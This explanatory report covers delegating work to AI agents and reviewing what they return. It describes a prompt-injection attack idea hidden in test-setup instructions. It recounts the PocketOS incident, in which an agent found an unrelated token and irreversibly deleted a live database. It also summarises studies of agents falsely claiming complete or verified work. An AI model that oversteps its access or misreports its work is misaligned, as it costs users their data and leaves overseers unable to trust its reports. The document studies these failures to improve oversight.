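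Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a supplier's receipt. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that might succeed, in which the instructions for running a project's tests include downloading a harmless-sounding program that steals data. The command looks routine, so neither a person nor a classifier has much reason to refuse it. Willison therefore favours keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

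### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. When it ran into a problem with its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It didn't have suitable access, so it searched for a token, a string of characters that lets a program log in, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also let its holder delete any volume, including the live one.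 The agent sent a single command to Railway's programming interface, which completed the deletion in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

The backups PocketOS could reach were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

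Leib (2026) reported on 30 April, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane and Railway had both confirmed the data was restored. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Early reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, had said three months of data were lost.

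When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it should have asked first. Crane calls this a confession, but the model produced it on request after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The explanation quotes a rule from the agent's instructions against destructive commands. Crane and the agent both described the rule as broken, but the quoted words cover commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion went through Railway. Even a better-worded rule would have been only an instruction that nothing in Railway's system enforced.

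Neither watching the run nor reviewing the code afterward would have helped much. Nine seconds is too short for most people to notice a command, understand it and react, and the code for the staging task could have been good even though the live database was gone.

### Permissions, undo and consent

Narrow permissions would have protected PocketOS even if nobody had recognised the danger. If the token had been able to change only web addresses, Railway would have refused the command. Crane wrote that users couldn't limit tokens at all. Railway's Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the way users created tokens didn't make the choice obvious. These options limit where a token works, not what it can do, so a token created to manage the live project's web addresses might still have been able to delete that project's data.

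The case also shows a weakness of narrow permissions, since the agent lacked the access it needed and went looking for more. If the officer denies an agent access to the bank portal but leaves the password in the expense folder, the restriction does little to keep the agent out. Permissions that are too narrow also cause more interruptions, because the agent has to ask for access it legitimately needs.

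Being able to reverse an action helps even when every other control has failed. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface deleted data immediately. Railway changed this within days, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that deletions through the interface now have the same 48-hour delay. With that delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion soon after discovering it. An undo period is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, though. Customers with missing bookings report the problem quickly, whereas the officer might not look for January's receipts until an audit. Some effects can't be undone. For example, changing an exposed password doesn't take back what someone has already read with it.

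The officer can require consent every time for these remaining actions, which might include sending an email, making a payment, and deleting anything without a separate backup. In its February data, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible. At roughly forty actions per session, the officer would get about one request every three sessions instead of forty in each. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different groups of users, but requests that rare should cause much less fatigue.

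The request has to describe the real effect of the action. At PocketOS, the agent might have asked in its own terms for permission to delete a staging volume, and a busy developer could reasonably have agreed. Railway could have used its own records to write a request that named the live database. Crane wants these confirmations to go through a separate channel, such as a text message, so that an agent can't complete them itself. Wu and colleagues recommend showing which files or resources an action will touch, but they leave it to future studies to test whether these previews improve decisions.

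When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. Just over a third mentioned seeing what the agent was doing and why, about a third mentioned firmer limits, and 19% mentioned being able to undo mistakes. Undo probably deserves more weight, because it is the only one of these that still helps after the agent has made a mistake that the permissions allowed and the person missed.

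For the expense job, most of this takes a few minutes to set up. The officer can back the limits in the brief with technical ones by making the receipts read-only, moving any passwords out of the folder, and leaving email and payments disconnected. The agent can then work through the 1,200 lines without asking for approval at each step, and the officer has to approve only requests that go outside the folder.

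## What comes back: the result, the report and the evidence

When the agent finishes with the expense folder, the officer receives the work package. Its main part is the artifact, the thing the agent made or changed. The rest is evidence, which can include a list of changes, test results, a log of the agent's actions, and a statement of what the agent couldn't do or didn't check.

In software, the package often arrives as a pull request, a proposed change held for review before anyone merges it into the main code. Suppose a website rejects email addresses with a plus sign. An agent corrects the rule that checks addresses, adds a test for the new behaviour, and opens a pull request with a short description.

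| Part | In the pull request | In the expense job | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The corrected rule and the new test | The edited copy of the workbook | Whatever a reviewer can confirm by reading or using it |
| List of changes | The diff | Every cell that differs from the original | The agent changed these things in these files and nothing else in them |
| Test results | Passes and failures from the project's tests | The total compared with the card statement | The result met these conditions when the test ran |
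| Action log | Commands run and files opened | Receipts opened and exchange rates looked up | The agent did or didn't take a particular step |
| Stated limitations | Kinds of address the agent didn't try | Lines that were hard to call | These places need a closer look |

It is easy to read too much into test results. In Schmalbach's experiment, the project's existing tests all passed despite the plus-sign bug, because none of them tried an address with a plus sign. An agent could truthfully have reported "all tests pass" before changing anything. Comparing the officer's total with the card statement has the same weakness. The agent wasn't allowed to change any amounts, so the two should match even if every receipt is on the wrong line. The comparison would reveal an altered or missing amount, but not two swapped taxi receipts. An error that passes the checks supplied with the result is called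 a silent defect.

Software computes a diff by comparing two versions of a file, so the diff includes edits that an agent might leave out of a list of changes it wrote itself. The officer can get something close to a diff by using the spreadsheet program to compare the two workbooks cell by cell. Neither comparison covers effects outside the workbook, such as the deleted January receipts.

An action log is more useful for disproving a claim than for proving one. If the software recorded every step and 70 of the 1,200 receipts are missing from the log, the agent didn't read those 70. Even if all 1,200 appear, the agent may have misread some.

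### The evidence behind a chat answer

The evidence for a chat answer is the reasoning the AI gives and any sources it cites. The answer usually comes without a list of changes or a log, because the AI hasn't changed anything.

When the officer asks for a matching formula, the chatbot can explain what each part does, and the officer can check that explanation without knowing how the chatbot arrived at the formula. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. This hardly matters for the formula, because the officer can try it on ten rows, but it matters more for advice the officer can't test, such as whether the company can reclaim tax on a tip. Then the officer needs the source, and has to check that it applies to the right country and year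 and supports the answer.

Some chat answers do make claims about actions, as when a chatbot may imply that it looked up the current tax rule but actually answered from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple test of this, in which a model gets a task that would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message failed to acknowledge the problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

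### Does asking for evidence help?

Schmalbach's June 2026 experiment tested whether an explicit delegation contract makes the returned work easier to review. It used a web program of about 600 lines and ten tasks of five types: repairing code that failed its tests, correcting faulty input checks, writing missing tests, tidying code, and updating documentation.

Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did the work. Each model received every task once as an ordinary request, written as a competent colleague would write it, and once as a written-out contract. Sonnet repeated the whole set, which gave 30 matched pairs. Four more runs added a fixed template for the agent's report, bringing the total to 64.

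Schmalbach scored the results in two ways. Automatic tests that the agents never saw checked whether they had solved each problem. Where the task was to write a missing test, for example, a program added a new fault to the code to check whether the agent's test would catch it. Three AI reviewers also rated every package, for a total of 192 reviews. They saw the task, the diff, the agent's report and the visible test results, but not which kind of brief the agent had received.

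Since all 64 runs passed the hidden checks and no agent touched a file outside its task, the contracts had no room to improve the work itself. They did improve the evidence, raising its average score from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. The score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. Reviewers also found the contract packages a little less ambiguous. The share of reviewers who accepted the work outright rose from 86% to 93%, though this increase could be due to chance.

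The largest differences were in what the agents put in their reports:

| Element of the report | Ordinary request | Explicit contract | Contract with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column covers only four runs, but it seems fairly clear that agents supplied most kinds of evidence when the brief asked for them and rarely otherwise. An officer who wants a list of doubtful lines should therefore ask for one, and shouldn't assume there were no doubtful lines just because the agent didn't list any.

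To produce the extra evidence, contract runs used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for) and took 38% longer, or 45 seconds instead of 33 on these small tasks. Schmalbach reports that the weaker model, Haiku, benefited about twice as much as Sonnet. The gap was smaller on the evidence score alone, where Haiku gained 1.00 point and Sonnet gained 0.75.

These results call for considerable caution. The reviewers were models from the same Claude family as the agents, not people. Schmalbach discloses that another Claude model built the test program, ran the study and drafted the paper. The contracts also required the agents to supply the kinds of evidence that the reviewers then scored, so part of the increase was almost guaranteed.

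The small tasks are a bigger problem because every agent succeeded at them, so the experiment can't show whether fuller reports help a reviewer reject bad work. Fuller reports might even make this harder, if a neat list of checks reassures someone who would otherwise have opened the file. Two of the three reviewers did notice when an agent reported repairing four failing tests although only two had been failing, which is mildly encouraging.

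### Why the agent's report is not independent evidence

Even a complete report is only the agent's own account of its work. Suppose a hotel bill from New York has the date 04/03, meaning 3 April, and the agent reads it as 4 March. It matches the bill to a line in March and reports that the dates agree. The report gives the officer no extra reason to trust the match, because both depend on the same misreading. If the agent also writes a test to compare the dates, the test will probably contain the same mistake.

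Asking the agent to recheck its work may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed immediately because the database lacked a column it needed.

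Agents can give a false impression without inventing anything. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them the agent had overstated what the work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, based on a real health check of the previous version.

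In a third case, the agent ran a program that looks for faults in code and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". One line showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but the line meant only that the program had run, and a later check found a formatting error. The equivalent in the expense job would be an agent that runs a matching script over all 1,200 lines and reports that they all match because the script finished without crashing.

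Yang and colleagues recommend checking a claim of success by asking which outcome the evidence establishes and under what conditions. They also recommend checking that a test result comes from the version the person is about to accept. An officer with several copies of the workbook could easily accept one that the agent had never tested.

Training may contribute to the problem. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders can't tell finished work from a convincing account of it, training will reward the account. As tasks become longer and more tedious, doing the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little. They didn't test this explanation, though they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

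A separate model can compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built such a detector on GPT-6 Astra and gave it their list of common reporting problems. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a set of real reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The detector can't help where the log is missing or incomplete, and it might miss a misread date.

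### How often agents claim too much

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of coding sessions, regardless of whether a user had complained. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues don't present 37% as the rate for coding agents in general.

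The experiment closest to the expense job is OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues. They asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a team's backlog of work or the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for each model to handle all of them at once. The researchers then used the logs to see which files the agents had read. They were lenient, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

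Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed its review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't disclose the omission. That makes 80% of incomplete runs misleading, or about 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that some defects might remain. For the officer, a report that the agent skipped 200 receipts is more useful than a false statement that it read them all, even if the workbook that comes with the honest report contains more errors.

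In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, called subagents. More reviews then covered every file, but for each model, at least 83% of the reviews that still had gaps were misleading.

These rates would probably be lower for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they used only five scenarios. But a folder of 1,200 receipts is also large and tedious, so their results are a reasonable warning for the officer.

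The companies' own measurements are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's final account contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes in a set of training environments shared with earlier models, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, which probably explains much of the gap from Yang and colleagues' 37%. The mix of tasks also differed. The Anthropic figure is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a user will encounter.

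OpenAI tested its models on coding tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misleading reports, such as false claims that an action or check was completed. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models therefore seem to do better on both companies' tests, though the officer can't tell from either result how often to expect a false report.

An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports lacked support, and all nine claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. This could be partly luck, because if one such admission in ten were false, a sample of 21 would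 still contain no false ones about one time in nine.

### Twenty-three kinds of failure

An agent can also report its work accurately and still disappoint the person who delegated it. Mittal and colleagues studied 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent behaved differently from what the user expected, and excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. An AI classifier found 6,623 such failures, which fell into 23 categories in seven groups.

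| Group | Categories | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Running on without progress; using far too much time or money; stopping early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignoring instructions; departing from the agreed plan; planning unwanted work; failing to adapt when circumstances change | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | False accounts of actions, of files and systems, of available tools, or of sources | 17.3% |
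| Limits of autonomy | Widening the task; acting without asking; bypassing security; asking needlessly; leaving the assigned role; giving subagents too much work or power | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Overconfidence; agreeing against the evidence; excessive flattery or apology; grading its own work too kindly | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing data to people or tools that shouldn't have it | 2.5% |
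| Deceptive optimisation | Passing the check while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

The shares reflect what people chose to post about, mostly in communities focused on coding and AI models, so they are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short written scenarios and asked whether they had experienced the same failure. The answers had almost no correlation with the Reddit shares. For example, excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

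The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. They rated bypassing security and exposing information as the most serious.

These were opinions about scenarios, with only 14 to 17 ratings per category, and the study didn't test whether users would notice the failures in real work. Some people may have rated a failure as more serious because it was hidden. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible did. Experience may make people better at noticing failures, but people also know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it.

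The ratings fit what the officer can find in a work package. The officer can see flattery in the report without looking for it. Comparing files will show that the agent has widened its task to February's ledger, and the log may show that it never opened a receipt it claims to have read. But a leaked password may not appear in either the workbook or the report.

After a failure, one participant began reviewing diffs every time instead of relying on the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues think that products should make this easier by providing evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays. Otherwise, users have to choose between a report that may be inaccurate and a raw record that is tedious to read.

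### Guessing in conversation

In conversation, the nearest equivalent of a false completion claim is a confident answer to a question the model can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The model works from memory, without a web search, and can decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

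In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). The rates for two Google models were much lower, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

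The hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 8. Its rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If another model answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 15 and declines 45, its rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, even though it gave more wrong answers.

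Guessing also produces some correct answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on the public part of the test, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The 59% hallucination rate and the 37% of work reports with an unfaithful claim do not show that delegating is safer than asking. The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, while the 37% covers all the reports in the sample. The 37% also counts whole reports, not individual claims. Reports averaged nearly six checkable claims in Yang and colleagues' test of their detector, while a short factual answer usually makes only one. If each of six claims had an independent 5% chance of being unfaithful, about 26% of reports would contain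 at least one unfaithful claim.

The tests also measure different faults. On AA-Omniscience, the model lacks a fact and can't look it up. In an ordinary chat it might be able to search, and the officer might never ask anything so obscure. An agent that falsely claims to have read every receipt has access to the receipts and to the record of its own actions, so it could have opened the remaining files or reported that it hadn't.

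Neither rate measures the errors that remain once the job is done. The officer may reject a wrong chat answer before using it, or copy it down 1,200 lines. An agent may give a false account of a correct workbook, or an honest account of one with mistakes. A fair comparison would involve giving the same folder to officers using a chatbot and officers using an agent, then counting the wrong matches left in their finished workbooks.

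## What checking costs and when delegation saves time

An agent may need only a few minutes to reconcile the expense folder, but delegating also takes up people's time. The officer writes the brief, reviews the work package, and redoes the job if it turns out to be wrong. Someone also has to deal with any escaped error, meaning one that the reviewer misses and that takes effect after acceptance. The expected cost of delegating, *E*, adds these up:

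*E* = *B* + *R* + (1 − *p*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

- *B* is the time to write the brief.
- *R* is the time to review the result.
- *p* is the chance that the result is sound.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a flaw, if there is one.
- *H* is the time to do the job by hand.
- *L* is the cost of an escaped error, including other people's time.

The formula treats a result as either sound or flawed. It assumes that the officer never rejects a sound result, and redoes the whole job correctly by hand after catching a flaw. It leaves out time spent waiting for the agent, because the officer can do other work then.

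### The expense folder in minutes

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the brief takes 15 minutes, the review takes 45, the job would take 240 by hand, and the agent's workbook has a 70% chance of being sound. If the officer catches every flaw, delegating costs

15 + 45 + 0.3 × 240 = 132 minutes.

Reviewers miss things, though. Take *d* = 0.39, a detection rate from research covered in the next section, and suppose an escaped error takes 600 minutes to put right. The cost becomes

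15 + 45 + 0.3 × (0.39 × 240 + 0.61 × 600) ≈ 198 minutes.

Delegating still saves 42 minutes compared with working by hand. The saving disappears when an error missed in review adds about 830 minutes, or nearly 14 hours.

Different assumptions would change these figures. If the officer wrongly rejected one in ten sound workbooks, the average time would rise by about 17 minutes. If the officer could fix a detected flaw in 30 minutes instead of starting again, it would fall by about 25 minutes.

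Now suppose the officer uses a chatbot. Eight answers at six minutes each take 48 minutes, and the officer's own work in the spreadsheet takes another 130, for a total of 178. The 198 minutes for delegation includes an allowance for escaped errors, so the chat figure needs one too. If chat has a 5% chance of the same 600-minute error, that adds an average of 30 minutes and brings the total to 208, which is 10 more than delegation.

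The ranking depends on how much an escaped error costs (all figures in minutes):

| Cost of an escaped error | By hand | Chat | Delegation with review | Delegation without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 193 | 143 | 105 |
| 600 | 240 | 208 | 198 | 195 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 228 | 271 | 315 |
| 1,500 | 240 | 253 | 363 | 465 |

Chat starts to take less time than reviewed delegation at about 676 minutes. Working by hand takes the least time in the last row only because the table assumes the officer makes no mistakes when doing so. If working by hand carried the same 5% risk as chat, it would always take longer than chat.

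The last column shows that a weak review is worth little. At 600 minutes, accepting the workbook unread takes slightly less time overall than spending 45 minutes on a review that catches 39% of flaws. The review starts to save time at about 625 minutes. However, the officer who skips it saves their own time, while the payroll team or an auditor may have to deal with the extra errors.

The comparison with chat also depends heavily on the 5%, which is a guess. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long fixing an error can take before AI stops saving time, by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. It uses data from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes,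 and 70.6% got it right. AI therefore saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes.

If the officer's risk in chat were 14% instead of 5%, the chat version would take 262 minutes, more than doing the job by hand. A 14% risk is probably too pessimistic for expenses, since the consultants' task was unfavourable for the model. But seeing every answer before using it doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

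### OpenAI's version of the calculation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, used a similar formula. An expert gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's running time and *w* is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. Over 220 tasks, the work took experts 404 minutes on average and review took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts and won 39% of the comparisons. Once review and rework were included, the expert using it was only 1.12 times faster, taking about 360 minutes instead of 404. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than working alone.

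This is the formula for *E*, except that it assumes perfect detection, and so has no *L*, and it counts the model's running time instead of the briefing time. Both differences make the model look better. The GDPval prompts supplied the full context of each task, and spending about 44 minutes writing such a prompt would cancel GPT-5's saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

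The treatment of rework, however, is too harsh. Any result that didn't beat the expert's own counted as a failure that the expert had to redo from scratch, although graders most often rated GPT-5's failures as acceptable but subpar. Lijo therefore gives a range for the speed-up, from 1.12 if every failed result needs a full redo to 3.56 if fixing one takes no time.

GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models would presumably win more often. At a win rate of 90%, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.6, and review takes 109 of the remaining 154 minutes. Even with a perfect model that worked instantly, the speed-up couldn't exceed 3.7 unless review became faster.

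*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the 220 tasks, records more of the time experts spend working with AI, including setup, prompting, monitoring and correction as well as review.

### Why some results are easier to check

In GDPval, review took 27% as long as the work on average, but the ratio can vary widely even between parts of one job. To match an expense line by hand, the officer has to search the folder for the right receipt and then compare the two. To check a match the agent has made, the officer only has to open the receipt it names and compare. But if the agent reports in the exceptions list that a line has no receipt, the officer can confirm this only by searching the folder, which is the work they delegated.

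Checking is quick when the result points to something specific that the reviewer can compare it with. It is slow when the possible error is an omission or when the reviewer has to form their own judgement first. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, contrasts two office jobs. An agent that reconciles a supplier's price list with a contract can attach a clause number to every changed price, so a person can verify the list quickly. To check that a summary of a quarter's customer feedback is faithful, the person would have to read the feedback.

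An agent can make its work easier to check by presenting the evidence in a useful form. Bradshaw recommends asking for each figure with its source file, the line it came from and the arithmetic. For the feedback summary, the agent could attach three customer comments to every claim. That would help the officer spot an invented complaint, but not a common complaint that the summary left out.

Lijo argues that cheaper checking reduces escaped errors more reliably than a better AI does. In Lijo's model, each further minute of checking has the same chance of finding a flaw that is still there, and a sensible worker stops when another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. Suppose finding a flaw takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above

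5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

The worker checks each draft until the chance of a remaining flaw falls to about 0.85%, so about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error whether the AI gets 5% or 30% of them wrong. A better AI saves checking time, but it improves quality only once its error rate drops below 0.85%. If finding a flaw takes half as long, the share of drafts that go out with an error also halves.

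The exact result depends on that assumption about how checking works. When Lijo tried other detection patterns, the rate of escaped errors no longer stayed constant. The effect of too much trust depended less on the detection pattern. A worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is checks less and lets more errors through. In Lijo's example, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are included.

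If 45 minutes of review catches 39% of flaws in the expense workbook, then under the same model finding a flaw takes about 91 minutes on average. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above 25%, and the best review length is about 16 minutes. The officer would gain more from making the workbook easier to check than from checking it for longer.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

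The formula covers one job at a time, but an officer with several agents has a queue of work to review. Suppose the officer can spend six hours a day on reviews, enough for eight work packages at 45 minutes each. If the agents return ten a day, the backlog grows by two a day. After 20 working days, 40 packages are waiting, which would take five working days to review.

Queues form even when the reviewer can keep up on average, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and review times, the average wait is

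*u* / (1 − *u*) × the average review time,

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. At 50%, a package waits 45 minutes. At 90% it waits nearly 7 working hours, and at 95% more than 14. A reviewer can clear the backlog by shortening each review, but will then probably catch fewer flaws. Chat rarely creates such a queue, because the chatbot answers only when the officer asks.

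Anthropic has published more detailed figures than any other company. It reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) that its developers merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like a peak. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, describes Anthropic's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. The early September figure is still nearly seven times the May average.

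These changes had already passed whatever review they received, so they measure output rather than the backlog. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to the systems for storing, building and testing code, and it replaced its version-control system in five months. Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026), a page that tracks the use of Anthropic's coding agent, cites a company filing from October that puts the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 average.

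In their study of Anthropic's workforce, Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports their finding in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent on "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. Agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed session time. Agents also wait while their users are away, so not all of that time was necessarily spent on review.

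*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week: 12 hours for marketing, 26 for legal and policy, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Most of that text probably doesn't need to be read, but someone has to decide which parts do, and the agents give little help with this. One engineer said that agents, like children, report trivial problems as urgently as serious ones.

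So far there is no clear sign that quality at Anthropic has suffered. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is some reassurance, but the comparison misses defects that nobody has noticed. Honeycomb, a software company, also reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that it more than doubled its daily merges without lowering its standards.

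Open-source maintainers have less control over how much work reaches them. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) counted 27.7 million public commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in one week of September 2025 and 57.8 million in one week of March 2026. Commits labelled as Claude Code's made up only about 8% of the increase, though developers can use AI without labelling the result. Over eight weeks from June to August 2026, Amplifying counted 4.43 million public pull requests from Claude, 92% of which were merged. A rate that high suggests that many were merged by developers accepting their own agents' work, rather than by maintainers judging strangers' contributions. Neither count measures the hours maintainers spent on review.

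The best figures for office work come from a survey of 6,000 workers in the US, the UK and Australia by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. According to rawveg's *Botsitting*, respondents estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours giving it context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. If the 11 hours don't already account for that time, the net saving is 4.6 hours. The survey covers all uses of AI, including chat. People are also bad at estimating such savings. In a 2025 study by the AI evaluator METR, experienced developers misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points, as Lijo notes.

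### Smaller tasks and automated tests

The officer could split the 1,200 lines into four batches of 300. If a flaw affects only one batch and the officer catches it, redoing the work takes 60 minutes instead of 240. With a 30% chance of a flaw and a 39% chance of catching it, splitting saves 21 minutes on average, but three extra handovers at five minutes each reduce that to 6. If the officer caught every flaw, the average saving would be 54 minutes before handovers, so splitting helps most when the officer is good at finding flaws.

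If the work is split into batches, an officer who checks the first batch before the agent starts the second can correct a wrong exchange-rate rule before it affects the other 900 lines. Agents may also do better on shorter jobs. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that took experts under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, but the short tasks were separate tasks, not parts of longer ones. Splitting can also introduce errors, for instance when a receipt is in one batch and the line it belongs to is in another.

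Automated tests take time to write but almost none to run. A short script could check that every line has a receipt or an exception, that no receipt appears twice without an explanation, and that matched amounts differ by no more than 2%. Suppose this cuts the review to 30 minutes and raises detection to 70%. The expected time for delegating falls from 198 minutes to 149, so a script that takes half an hour to write saves time overall in the first month. It would still miss two swapped taxi receipts for nearly the same amount. The officer should choose what the script checks instead of leaving that to the agent.

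### Checking a sample

Another option is to check every line where an error would be expensive and a random sample of the rest. A sample is likely to include errors that affect many lines. If 5% of the matches are wrong, 40 random receipts have an 87% chance of including at least one wrong match. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 33%, and the sample would almost certainly miss a single wrong line.

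If the officer finds no errors in forty receipts, that shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 7%, so some 85 lines could still be wrong. Sorting by amount helps the officer find expensive errors, but it misses a series of small ones with the same cause, such as tax reclaimed on every restaurant tip.

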